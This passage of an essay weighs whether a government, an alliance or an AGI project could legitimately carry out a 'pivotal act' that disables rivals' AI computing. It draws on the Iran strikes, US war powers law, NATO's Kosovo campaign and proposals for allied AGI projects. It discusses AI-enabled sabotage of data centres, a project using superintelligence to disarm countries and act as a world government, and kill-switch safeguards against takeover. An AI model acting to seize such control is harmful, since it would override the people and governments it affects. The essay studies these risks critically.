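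The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on the 13th, the day Israel started bombing. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had let no inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's security chief also refused to send the country's enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

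Iran chose to shut the inspectors out, but the Security Council had warned in 1981 that bombing inspected sites would endanger inspection. Similarly, a government that destroys the AI data centres it knows about may lose track of the chips it missed.

### What Congress can authorize

The strikes on Iran also show how far domestic approval can make an act legitimate, because American law has an unusually detailed procedure for granting it. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents of both parties have interpreted this as allowing them to order smaller uses of force without congressional approval.

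Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, describes the test that government lawyers apply when a president uses force without asking Congress. The president must reasonably conclude that force would serve sufficiently important national interests. The operation must also fall short of a "war" in its nature, scope and duration. The lawyers usually take "war" to mean long and substantial fighting that puts US personnel at significant risk. They base much of this on history, arguing that Congress has so often let presidents use force this way that it has in effect accepted the practice.

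Congress tried to limit the practice with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. A president must consult Congress beforehand where possible and report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must then stop within 60 days of that report unless Congress has authorized the operation, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) describes how presidents get around the limit. Some have treated each round of fighting as a separate conflict with its own 60 days. The Obama administration argued that a campaign of limited, low-risk air strikes did not amount to "hostilities".

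In June 2025 the time limit hardly mattered, because the American strike was over almost at once. Trump reported it to Congress the next day, relying on his own constitutional powers and claiming no authorization from Congress. After Israel's first attacks, a Democratic senator had introduced a bill to bar hostilities with Iran without such authorization. The Senate took it up only after the American bombing and rejected it by 53 votes to 47, almost entirely on party lines. Congress never approved the strike and so gave no mandate for it, although a government lawyer might later count its refusal to forbid further strikes as acquiescence.

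The 2026 war gave Congress more time, but its votes did not stop the fighting. When the 60 days ran out on 1 May, Trump wrote that the hostilities had ended with the April ceasefire, although the navy was still enforcing the blockade. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct him to withdraw US forces from hostilities with Iran. The Senate agreed by 50 to 48 on 23 June. Both chambers had voted to end military operations before, but Anderson points out that they had never done so in a form the president cannot veto. A White House official said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

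The official had a legal point, because the two chambers had passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, such a resolution probably cannot bind the president. A joint resolution would bind him, but he can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In practice, a president can start a war without majority support in Congress and continue it unless two-thirds of both chambers object. In July the House passed a second resolution as the war escalated, but the Senate rejected a similar one, as the Associated Press reported in *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

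Anderson argues that the June resolution still weakens the claim that Congress has acquiesced, and that it might make judges more willing to hear a case they would normally avoid. But any remedy that takes months would come too late for a pivotal act. If an AI can disable the world's chips in an afternoon, the president could comply with the reporting rule by telling Congress two days afterwards.

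### Why a vote at home does not bind outsiders

If Congress had voted unanimously on 21 June 2025 to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, the constitutional dispute would have disappeared, and Americans who disliked the decision would have had to accept that their own representatives had made it. Iran's complaint would have been the same, because it was about the UN Charter, and Iranians do not elect the US Congress. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, a Just Security article criticising the 2026 war, lists the violations of the Constitution and the Charter separately, and a vote in Congress could have cured only the constitutional one.

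American law on the use of force is also designed to protect Americans. The government's test covers national interests and danger to US personnel, but not harm to foreigners as a separate factor. If an AI disabled every data centre in China without endangering any US soldiers, that might therefore count as less of a "war" than a month of bombing in Iran.

Countries that neither attacked nor threatened anyone can suffer too. On 23 June 2025 Iran answered the American strike by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar. Qatar, which had no say in Washington's decision to strike, protested that Iran had violated its sovereignty and airspace.

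A defender of the strikes could rightly reply that self-defence has never required the attacker's consent. If Iran had been about to use a nuclear weapon, Israel would have been as entitled to stop it as Locke's traveller was to shoot the robber. But then the threat would justify the force, and a vote in the Israeli parliament or the US Congress would add nothing to Israel's right against Iran. At most, a vote would give outsiders some evidence that people other than the president had examined the threat and believed in it. That evidence is stronger if legislators see the raw intelligence and feel free to vote no, and weaker if they split almost entirely by party, as the Senate did in 2025.

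A government that carried out a pivotal act alone would be in a weaker position than Israel or the United States was. Iran had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its inspection duties. Even so, the treaty gave no single member a right to bomb Iran. No comparable treaty forbids countries from building AGI, so the target of a pivotal act could say that it had broken no promise.

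### Sabotage between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that states would sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and if that failed they could attack data centres openly. The paper called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and said it already described the great powers' situation. It also warned that a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence would invite a Chinese attack.

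Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when to attack, without anyone's authorization, and the fear of attack is supposed to keep any state from trying to dominate the rest. That would answer part of the worry about usurpation, since no state could impose its will on everybody. But only states able to cripple a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would have this protection. A country like Kenya would depend on the restraint of governments it could not threaten.

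Critics, among them Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a laboratory is a month or five years from superintelligence. If nobody knows where the red line is, a state may cross it by accident or attack a project that posed no danger. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, especially if the project spreads its computing over many sites. Attacking the data centres of a nuclear power could also start a nuclear war.

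MAIM's defenders can answer that a threat of attack may deter even if the attack might fail, because a government might not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals could ruin. Iran is some evidence against this, since it enriched uranium for years under open threats of attack and put its plant at Fordow deep underground. The two precedents are less useful for judging the risk of escalation, because neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

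### Is an act unilateral if a government backs it?

Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether an act with government backing can be a pivotal act. One contrasted unilateral pivotal acts with government-backed efforts to slow AI down. The other replied that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that a moratorium agreed on by several governments would count as one if it held until alignment research caught up. This commenter thought a moratorium probably wouldn't last that long with existing means of enforcement, but that limited AI systems might help by improving cybersecurity and the monitoring of chips. The act and the moratorium could then be parts of one plan.

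The first commenter did not accept this. The commenter used "pivotal act" to mean one that relied on extremely powerful tools of enforcement, and could hardly imagine a consensus for that inside a single US intelligence agency, let alone across the US government or between the United States and the European Union. The commenter argued that such an act would surprise nearly everyone with influence in the world, destroy trust and cause conflict, perhaps raising the risk of extinction even if it delayed superintelligence. The commenter therefore kept calling all such acts unilateral, whoever had approved them.

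The two used "unilateral" differently. One was asking how many parties could take part, and the other how many would be surprised. Diplomats usually call a single government's act unilateral. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, described the strikes as "unilateral", although a government had ordered them. Nine days later the United States joined in, and the bombing was no longer unilateral in Rubio's sense. It had still surprised the IAEA's inspectors, who had packed for a visit to Isfahan, and the Iranians had not agreed to any of it.

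This suggests that an act's legitimacy depends less on how many governments support it than on whom it binds. Governments that each enforce a moratorium at home, like the countries installing Critch's emitters, use only authority they already have. If one of them used AI to shut down data centres in another country without that country's agreement, it could again be accused of usurpation.

### A national AI project

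The United States could take control of its leading laboratories or build its own state project. A pivotal act would then no longer depend on a company's founders. The president would give the order, officials would carry it out, and voters could punish the president's party at the next election. For Americans, this would remove much of the objection to a laboratory acting alone.

If a state carried out the act itself, the executor and the authorizer would also be parts of the same government. A private company that wants permission must persuade someone outside it, but a president who controls the AI can approve their own plan. Congress would be the natural check, but its existing powers are poorly suited to this case. The War Powers Resolution applies when US armed forces enter hostilities, and a president could argue that software sabotage involves neither troops nor an exchange of fire.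 If the president treated it as covert action, the law would require a written finding and notice to the intelligence committees, usually in advance, but not the committees' approval.

Congress has more leverage through funding. After Trump vetoed a joint resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen during his first term, the resolution's supporters put limits on some of that involvement into later defence bills, which he had to sign to get the funding he wanted. A national AI project would probably need new money every year. Congress could refuse to fund any operation against foreign computing unless it had voted for that operation, and it could set the targets and time limit before the AI was capable of carrying it out. Such a law would be a real mandate, given in advance and on stated terms, but Congress represents only about 4% of the world's people.

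## A coalition of democracies without a UN mandate: Kosovo in 1999

An alliance can represent more people than one country's legislature, and its members can restrain one another. In 1999 NATO, a military alliance of 19 elected governments, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop attacks on civilians in the province of Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorized the bombing. This is the closest case to a group of democracies giving itself a mandate to use force for the good of people outside it.

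### How NATO went to war

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two remaining republics, and most of its two million people were ethnic Albanians. Slobodan Milošević had revoked the province's autonomy in 1989, and by 1998 he was president of Yugoslavia. That year his forces burned villages while fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, a guerrilla group that wanted independence. More than 2,000 people died within a year and over 300,000 fled, according to Britain's statement at the UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999).

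The UN Security Council passed three resolutions on Kosovo in 1998. It found a threat to peace in the region and demanded that Yugoslavia stop attacking civilians, but it never authorized force. Danilo Türk, Slovenia's ambassador, said that early drafts had gone further and that the permanent members could not agree on them.

NATO threatened air strikes in October 1998, and Milošević agreed to limit his forces and admit unarmed monitors. The violence soon resumed. Talks at Rambouillet, near Paris, produced a peace plan that offered the province self-government under the protection of NATO-led troops. Kosovo Albanian leaders signed it in March 1999, but Yugoslavia would not accept foreign troops on its territory and refused to sign. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

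NATO decides by consensus, so any member can stop a decision by objecting. In January its members agreed that Javier Solana, the secretary general, could order the strikes. Three more countries joined NATO on 12 March, bringing it to 19 members, and none of them blocked the campaign. Most Greeks opposed the campaign, but their government let it go ahead and kept Greek aircraft out of it.

NATO did not ask the Security Council for permission. The Dutch ambassador said that one or two permanent members, meaning Russia and China, had made a resolution unattainable. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, replied that nobody had ever introduced a draft or even raised one with Russia informally. The international lawyer Louis Henkin, in *Kosovo and the Law of Humanitarian Intervention*, thought NATO could plausibly assume a veto. He was probably right, but because NATO never asked,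 Russia never had to defend a veto in public, and nobody knows how many of the other members would have voted yes.

The 19 allied governments agreed on the bombing, but they did not share a legal theory for it either. Britain called it a lawful exception justified by overwhelming humanitarian necessity. France and the Netherlands relied on Yugoslavia's breaches of the 1998 resolutions, though the Security Council had passed those only because they did not authorize force.

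### The vote on 26 March

Two days into the bombing, Russia, Belarus and India asked the Council to declare it a flagrant violation of the Charter and demand that it stop. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the draft, and twelve members voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). Five of the twelve belonged to NATO, and the other seven were Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. Miller's *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (1999) reports that the size of Russia's defeat surprised many diplomats.

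The United States, Britain and France could have vetoed the draft, but it got only three of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. The seven council members outside NATO that voted no could have abstained instead.

Refusing to condemn an act is different from authorizing it. Malaysia's ambassador said at the UN Security Council's *3989th Meeting* (1999) that the Council should approve any use of force, and regretted that others had acted outside it. He voted against the draft resolution because it ignored what Yugoslav forces were doing to civilians. Gabon, which had told the Council that it opposed the use of force in principle, also voted against the draft. If a failed condemnation counted as permission, any permanent member could authorize its own wars by vetoing criticism of them.

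### Illegal but legitimate

The best-known verdict on the bombing came from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel set up by Sweden's prime minister and led by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a former Swedish minister. *The Kosovo Report* (2000) concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the Commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

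The Commission thought NATO's threats during the negotiations had also violated the Charter. Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the bombing. The Commission found that NATO had not provoked the expulsions but had helped create the conditions that made them feasible. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO killed about 500 civilians.

The Commission also worried about precedent, so it proposed conditions for any future intervention without the Council's approval, three of which were essential. There had to be severe and sustained violations of human rights, or a collapse of government that exposed civilians to great suffering. The overriding aim had to be to protect the victims. The method had to be likely to end the catastrophe quickly while sparing civilians.

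Other conditions would make an intervention more or less acceptable. The interveners should first have tried peaceful means, and they should obey the laws of war even more strictly than usual. They should have collective support, shown by both a multilateral decision and the number of countries taking part. Neither the Council nor the International Court of Justice should have condemned the operation. Afterwards the interveners should stay and pay for the recovery. The Commission wanted the UN General Assembly to adopt such a framework, which would have given later coalitions a rule they had not written themselves, but the Assembly never adopted one.

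By Simmons's definitions, the Commission's two main reasons, exhausted diplomacy and a freed population, are about justification. They are good grounds for anyone to act, but they do not explain why NATO in particular had a right to decide. The Commission's conditions about collective support and the absence of condemnation come closer to legitimacy, because they concern what other states think of the decision. But they count other states' silence in the interveners' favour, and silence is much weaker than consent. Applying the phrase "illegal but legitimate" to a pivotal act could therefore mislead people by suggesting that the executor had acquired a right to rule, when the Commission had found, at most, that NATO had good grounds for acting.

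### What Resolution 1244 approved

NATO's leaders had bypassed the Council in March, but they wanted its help with the aftermath. On 23 April NATO (1999) announced that it would seek a resolution providing for an international force and a temporary administration in Kosovo. Milošević accepted peace terms on 3 June. A week later, with his troops withdrawing and the bombing suspended, the Council passed Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining.

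The resolution authorized a security force to use "all necessary means" to keep the ceasefire, disarm the Kosovo Liberation Army and make it safe for refugees to return. It also put Kosovo under a UN administration. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Welcoming Yugoslavia's Acceptance of Peace Principles, Authorizes Civil, Security Presence* (1999), neither approves nor condemns the bombing, which let governments that disagreed about it vote for the same document. Yugoslavia had wanted the Council to hold NATO's members responsible and make them pay compensation. China complained that the text did not mention the disaster the bombing had caused. Russia co-sponsored the resolution, and Lavrov insisted that it allowed no use of force beyond the peace agreement.

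So the Council authorized what happened after 10 June but not the 78 days of bombing before it. This fits Locke's view that later consent gives a usurper title only from the day it is given. The case also shows why Locke required that people be free to refuse. The Council welcomed Yugoslavia's acceptance of the peace terms, but under those terms, which were attached to the resolution, the bombing would end only if Yugoslavia accepted.

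The authorization was hard to withdraw. It was for an initial 12 months and would continue unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could veto an end to it. NATO-led troops were still in Kosovo 25 years later. The Council had also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, yet when Kosovo declared independence in 2008, the United States and most other NATO members recognised it over Serbia's objections. An executor that won similar approval for temporary control of the world's chips could keep that control indefinitely if one permanent member was willing to veto its removal.

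Nobody with legal authority ruled on whether NATO was entitled to bomb. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction. The prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed how NATO conducted the campaign and declined to open an investigation. The Commission did judge the decision to bomb, but it was a private panel with no legal authority.

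### The objections of Russia, China, India and the Non-Aligned Movement

Yugoslavia's representative asked whether responsibility for international peace and security lay with the Security Council or "the usurper, NATO". Usurpation is also the central charge against a pivotal act.

Lavrov said that NATO's members were not entitled to decide the fate of other sovereign states. He pointed out that NATO's members also belonged to the UN, and that their duties under the Charter overrode any others. He did not defend attacks on civilians, but he argued that states may fight violations of the law only by lawful means, just as no court in a democracy would uphold illegal methods of fighting crime. He also complained that the Western powers had planned the military side of the peace plan behind Russia's back.

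China called Kosovo an internal matter for Yugoslavia, said that only the Council could decide whether a situation threatened international peace, and denounced "the strong bullying the weak". India said that no country or group of countries, however powerful, could take it upon itself to attack others, and that doing so would be a return to anarchy. When NATO's members said they were acting for the international community, India's ambassador replied that representatives of half of humanity had already disagreed.

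His figure was too high. China, India and Russia had about two-fifths of the world's people, though NATO's members had only about 13%. Population is also a poor measure of consent, since China's government had never faced a national election. Even so, NATO's claim to act for the international community was weak if most of that community had not expressed a view.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that had stayed out of the Cold War blocs, was more cautious. Its *Statement on the situation in Kosovo, Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1999) reaffirmed the Council's primary responsibility for peace and called for an end to all hostilities, but did not name or condemn NATO. The movement's members were divided: India had sponsored Russia's draft, while Malaysia had voted against it.

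Many governments that could tolerate the bombing of Yugoslavia would not grant NATO, or anyone else, a standing right to do the same. In April 2000 the leaders of the Group of 77, a bloc of well over a hundred developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the UN Charter or international law. Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement repeated the rejection in 2004.

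Some of the objectors have been inconsistent. Türk reminded the Council that in 1971 a state in Asia had used force without the Council's permission, in a case of extreme necessity that other countries widely understood. The state, which he did not name, was India. It had invaded East Pakistan during mass killings there and helped create Bangladesh. Russia had warned that Kosovo would set a dangerous precedent, and in 2014 it cited that precedent to defend its annexation of Crimea. Their inconsistency does not show that they were wrong in 1999. Russia's later conduct even supports its warning, because it shows how easily another government can use an exception that a coalition makes for itself.

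### Buchanan and Keohane's procedure

Much of the criticism of NATO was that it judged its own case. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published less than a year after the US-led invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to design a coalition that could not do so. They addressed a harder problem than Kosovo, where the violence had already begun, because preventive force, like the raid on Osirak, is used before an attack is imminent. Most pivotal acts would also come before an attack was imminent.

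Buchanan and Keohane start from the human rights of everyone, including people in the country under attack. They argue that a total ban on preventive force could leave people exposed to terrible harm, but that letting each state decide would invite error and abuse. They would therefore allow preventive force only under a four-step procedure that holds governments accountable both for attacking and for refusing to allow an attack.

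1. A state that wants to use preventive force presents its evidence to the Security Council. It also agrees in advance to let an impartial body judge its claims afterwards.
2. If the Council authorizes the attack, the state may go ahead. If not, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, with the same obligations.
3. After the attack, the impartial body investigates and compares what it finds with what the attackers had said.
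4. If the attack was unjustified, the states behind it face penalties, such as compensating the country they attacked. If it was justified, those that opposed it in the Council face a cost too, such as a larger share of the bill for reconstruction.

The penalties are meant to make governments honest. Suppose a government privately thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour is building a biological weapon, but tells the Council the chance is 90%. If it must pay $100 billion for attacking wrongly, its expected penalty for attacking is $70 billion, compared with $10 billion for a government that really believes the 90% figure. This discourages bluffing governments much more than sincere ones. The penalty for wrongly opposing an attack puts similar pressure on a permanent member that wants to protect an ally.

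The coalition gives a state with a good case another place to seek authorization when a veto blocks the Council, and the threat of being bypassed gives the Council a reason to take evidence seriously. Buchanan and Keohane prefer democracies for this role because their governments answer to voters and a free press, which makes a false case for war harder to sustain. But those voters are the governments' own citizens, so the people under attack have to rely on the review and the compensation.

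NATO would have failed the first step of this procedure because it never put a request to the Council. It also did not promise to accept a binding review or to pay if it turned out to be wrong.

### Replies to the proposal

The philosopher Steven Lee attacked the moral argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), disputing that preventive force can sometimes be justified. Better institutions cannot fully answer his objection, because the people who would die in a preventive war have not yet attacked anyone, and their government may still change its mind. A fair vote can improve the forecast of an attack, but it can't make those people guilty of one that has not happened. Buchanan and Keohane replied in the same issue with *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005).

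One possible defence is that imposing a grave risk on people already wrongs them, which is why the police may arrest conspirators before they strike. This would justify acting against a laboratory that was knowingly building an AI likely to kill everyone, but not against bystanders who merely own chips.

Banta (2018) considers Buchanan and Keohane's scheme and a similar one by the political scientist Michael Doyle the most sophisticated proposals of this type, but he thinks the whole idea is a folly. He draws on the principle that a war must not do more harm than it prevents, and on the question of what the victors owe afterwards. Kosovo shows why the aftermath matters, because a coalition that asks for permission to bomb for a few weeks may end up occupying the territory for decades. No authorizer can weigh the consequences of such an occupation in advance with much confidence.

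Enforcement is another weakness, because a review body that found against the United States would still need a way to make it pay. Before attacking, a coalition could place the money under other countries' control. Governments that refused would reveal how much they trusted their own evidence.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later proposed an arrangement that relies more on consent. Governments could agree beforehand to let others intervene on their territory if mass violence broke out there and the Council failed to act. Countries could make a similar agreement about data centres. That would answer the charge of usurpation for the countries that signed, but not for those that refused, which are the ones a pivotal act would mainly have to stop.

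### From one province to every country

A coalition of democracies that wanted to authorize a pivotal act today would face the same obstacle as NATO did, because China or Russia could veto a Security Council resolution. Like NATO, it could claim that several governments had examined the case and that any of them could have said no. Requiring everyone's agreement is a safeguard because each additional government makes a mistaken approval less likely, provided that the governments judge independently. The opposite is true when a laboratory needs only one willing state, since each additional state it can ask makes a mistaken approval more likely.

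In 1999 the allies often did not judge independently. On 7 May American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, but China rejected this explanation. If the American account is true, the 18 other governments did not prevent the error because they were relying on the same intelligence. Members of an AI coalition might similarly all depend on one laboratory's evidence that its system was safe, or even on the system's own analysis.

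A coalition planning a pivotal act would find it much harder to win the outside support that NATO received. Brazil and Malaysia could vote against condemning the bombing because the bombs were falling on Yugoslavia. If the coalition were about to disable computers in those countries, their governments would be voting on an attack on themselves. NATO could also point to a population that wanted its help, since Kosovo Albanian leaders had signed the peace plan and neighbouring Albania backed the strikes. A pivotal act destroys the property and risks the lives of the same people it is supposed to save, and most of them have not asked for it.

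The evidence for a pivotal act would also be weaker than the evidence for intervening in Kosovo. By March 1999 the Council had declared Kosovo a threat to peace, monitors had reported on the violence, and refugees were crossing the borders every day. The case for a pivotal act would rest on a forecast about a machine that nobody had built yet, and experts disagree about such forecasts. The Commission's first condition, severe and sustained violations of human rights, would not be met, so a coalition could not simply use the verdict on Kosovo to justify its own act.

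NATO's campaign also lasted long enough for people to react to it. Any ally could have withdrawn its support during the 78 days, journalists reported on the bombs that went astray, and Russia helped negotiate the end. An AI that disabled the world's chips in an afternoon would give the coalition's members no chance to reconsider their decision.

Buchanan and Keohane's first step could make matters worse by warning the target. NATO had openly threatened Yugoslavia for months, and Yugoslavia could not move Kosovo out of range. But a government that heard the Council debating an attack on its AI project could hide chips, copy its models to other sites or rush to finish. A coalition could reduce this danger by asking for a conditional mandate years in advance, before it had a particular project to target.

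The review afterwards would also be much less reliable. Inspectors can search a defeated country for weapons and report if there are none, but they can't inspect a superintelligence that a rival might have built two years later. They might find reckless plans or poor safety tests, but the executor could always claim that the world had been close to disaster. If the executor's own AI went wrong and killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold a review. The penalty works against governments that exaggerate a danger they don't believe in, but the people most likely to attempt a pivotal act would believe in the danger completely. A $100 billion penalty would not deter a government that sincerely expects extinction, even if its forecast was badly mistaken.

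## A coalition of democracies that builds AGI together

Democracies could build the first AGI together. Unlike NATO's members in 1999, who were deciding how to use aircraft they already had, they would have to settle who controls the AGI before it existed, while each government could still refuse to take part. Two detailed proposals describe such a project. Both are meant to put one project far ahead of all the others, which might let it stop its rivals, though neither includes a request for permission to carry out a pivotal act.

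### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He expects the largest training runs and their computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could share the cost and supply things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. He compares the partnership to the US-led F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies pay for different levels of access.

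The partnership would start with a pilot project and, if that went well, gradually absorb private projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a time. This would take the place of a government ban on companies training frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

To compare this with the alternatives, Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties.

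| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

A project is secure if its AI is hard to steal, and safe if nobody deploys the AI before testing it rigorously. It is non-adversarial if it avoids a harmful race, and peaceful if it does not provoke conflict. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy and last on feasibility. The private project ranks the reverse, and is the most feasible because several companies are already pursuing one.

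The ranks are Belfield's own judgement, and he notes that AI governance researchers don't agree on which kind of project is best. The ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between projects, so the allied project might be far more legitimate than a national one or only slightly more.

The table leaves out a project led by the United Nations. Belfield was comparing Western projects, and he thought a joint project with China was neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of the risk of espionage. But the allied project's first place on legitimacy is less impressive when the table omits its most obvious competitor.

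Belfield's definition of "legitimate" also differs from the right to decide for others, which a pivotal act needs. He calls a project legitimate if people widely accept it as "fair, appropriate or right" and it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. He adds that AI may change society so profoundly that it requires democratic consent. An allied project could meet most of these criteria by being popular and sharing its medicines with Kenya, even if Kenyans had never agreed to let it make decisions for them.

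Even the allies would have little formal power. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, because voting could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies could complain or withdraw, and the threat to withdraw would matter while the United States still needed their money and chips. Once the AGI was running in clusters on American soil, an ally that left would take very little with it.

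Belfield argues that rivals would fear a surprise attack less from an allied project than from a national one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments in secret to join such a plan. That is a good argument if the American president needs those governments' agreement, but under the terms Belfield himself expects, the president would not need it.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

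*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill of Forethought, sets out a plan that gives allies real votes. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. The plan is named after Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning non-founders that have agreed not to train frontier models. The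 project would divide half of that equally among those countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy it, whether an outsider is in good standing and how to enforce the project's agreements. Members would also need approval for any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Forethought attaches a draft treaty in plain English, under which major decisions would need only two-thirds of the votes, without the separate agreement of the founders.

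The plan also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the kill switches, according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement.

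Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the AI, access to trade in AI products, and a share of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would cut them off from AI-related trade.

Forethought compares the plan with three alternatives, including the one that Belfield left out.

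- A project run by the United States alone would be less bureaucratic and might keep its secrets better. But it would be less legitimate, less likely to share its benefits and easier for one country to turn into a dictatorship.
- Regulated private companies would concentrate power less and might innovate more. But they would race one another, leaving less time to deal with misaligned AI.
- A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. But it would be harder to set up, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council.

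MacAskill tentatively thinks a coalition of democracies is the best feasible option, though he does not think it is the most legitimate one. He has become more hesitant because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI progress will be less explosive and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### A project that turns into a government

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. If its makers know how to align the AGI, somebody must choose the principles it follows, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's board the final say. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon have superintelligence, which it might use to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone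 else from building a rival system. Unless other governments stepped in quickly, the board would decide what happened to the world, including whether to give any power back.

Preventing anyone else from building superintelligence is a pivotal act. If the argument is right, permission to build AGI may also be permission to carry out a pivotal act. Outsiders could no longer resist the result of a vote held after the project has superintelligence, so they would need to agree before construction started to terms on what the project could do to them.

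The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project can achieve it without outside help. Other countries might also keep the balance by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Forethought calls its conclusions weakly held and says other considerations could outweigh them. Still, it thinks the possibility of a world government makes some kinds of project more desirable:

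- Governments should lead it, because company boards were never designed to wield political power and a company's AGI might obey its chief executive.
- Several governments should share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it.
- Those governments should be democracies, since a project open to all would ask the United States to give up so much power that it might go ahead alone.

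Forethought also wants fixed voting weights. After AGI, a country might increase its population very rapidly with digital citizens or artificial wombs, so one vote per person would reward whichever country grew fastest. One vote per country would instead give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

These rules would make it harder for one person to seize control of the project, but they don't justify the board governing people whose countries never joined. If the project is likely to become a world government, its founding treaty is in effect a constitution for eight billion people, written by nine governments. The benefits and promises Forethought offers the rest of the world would give outsiders reasons to accept the project, but on Simmons's account, it would need their actual acceptance to have any right over them.

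### Interim rules and a convention

Forethought would address some of this by making the first rules temporary. Its draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and people may do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

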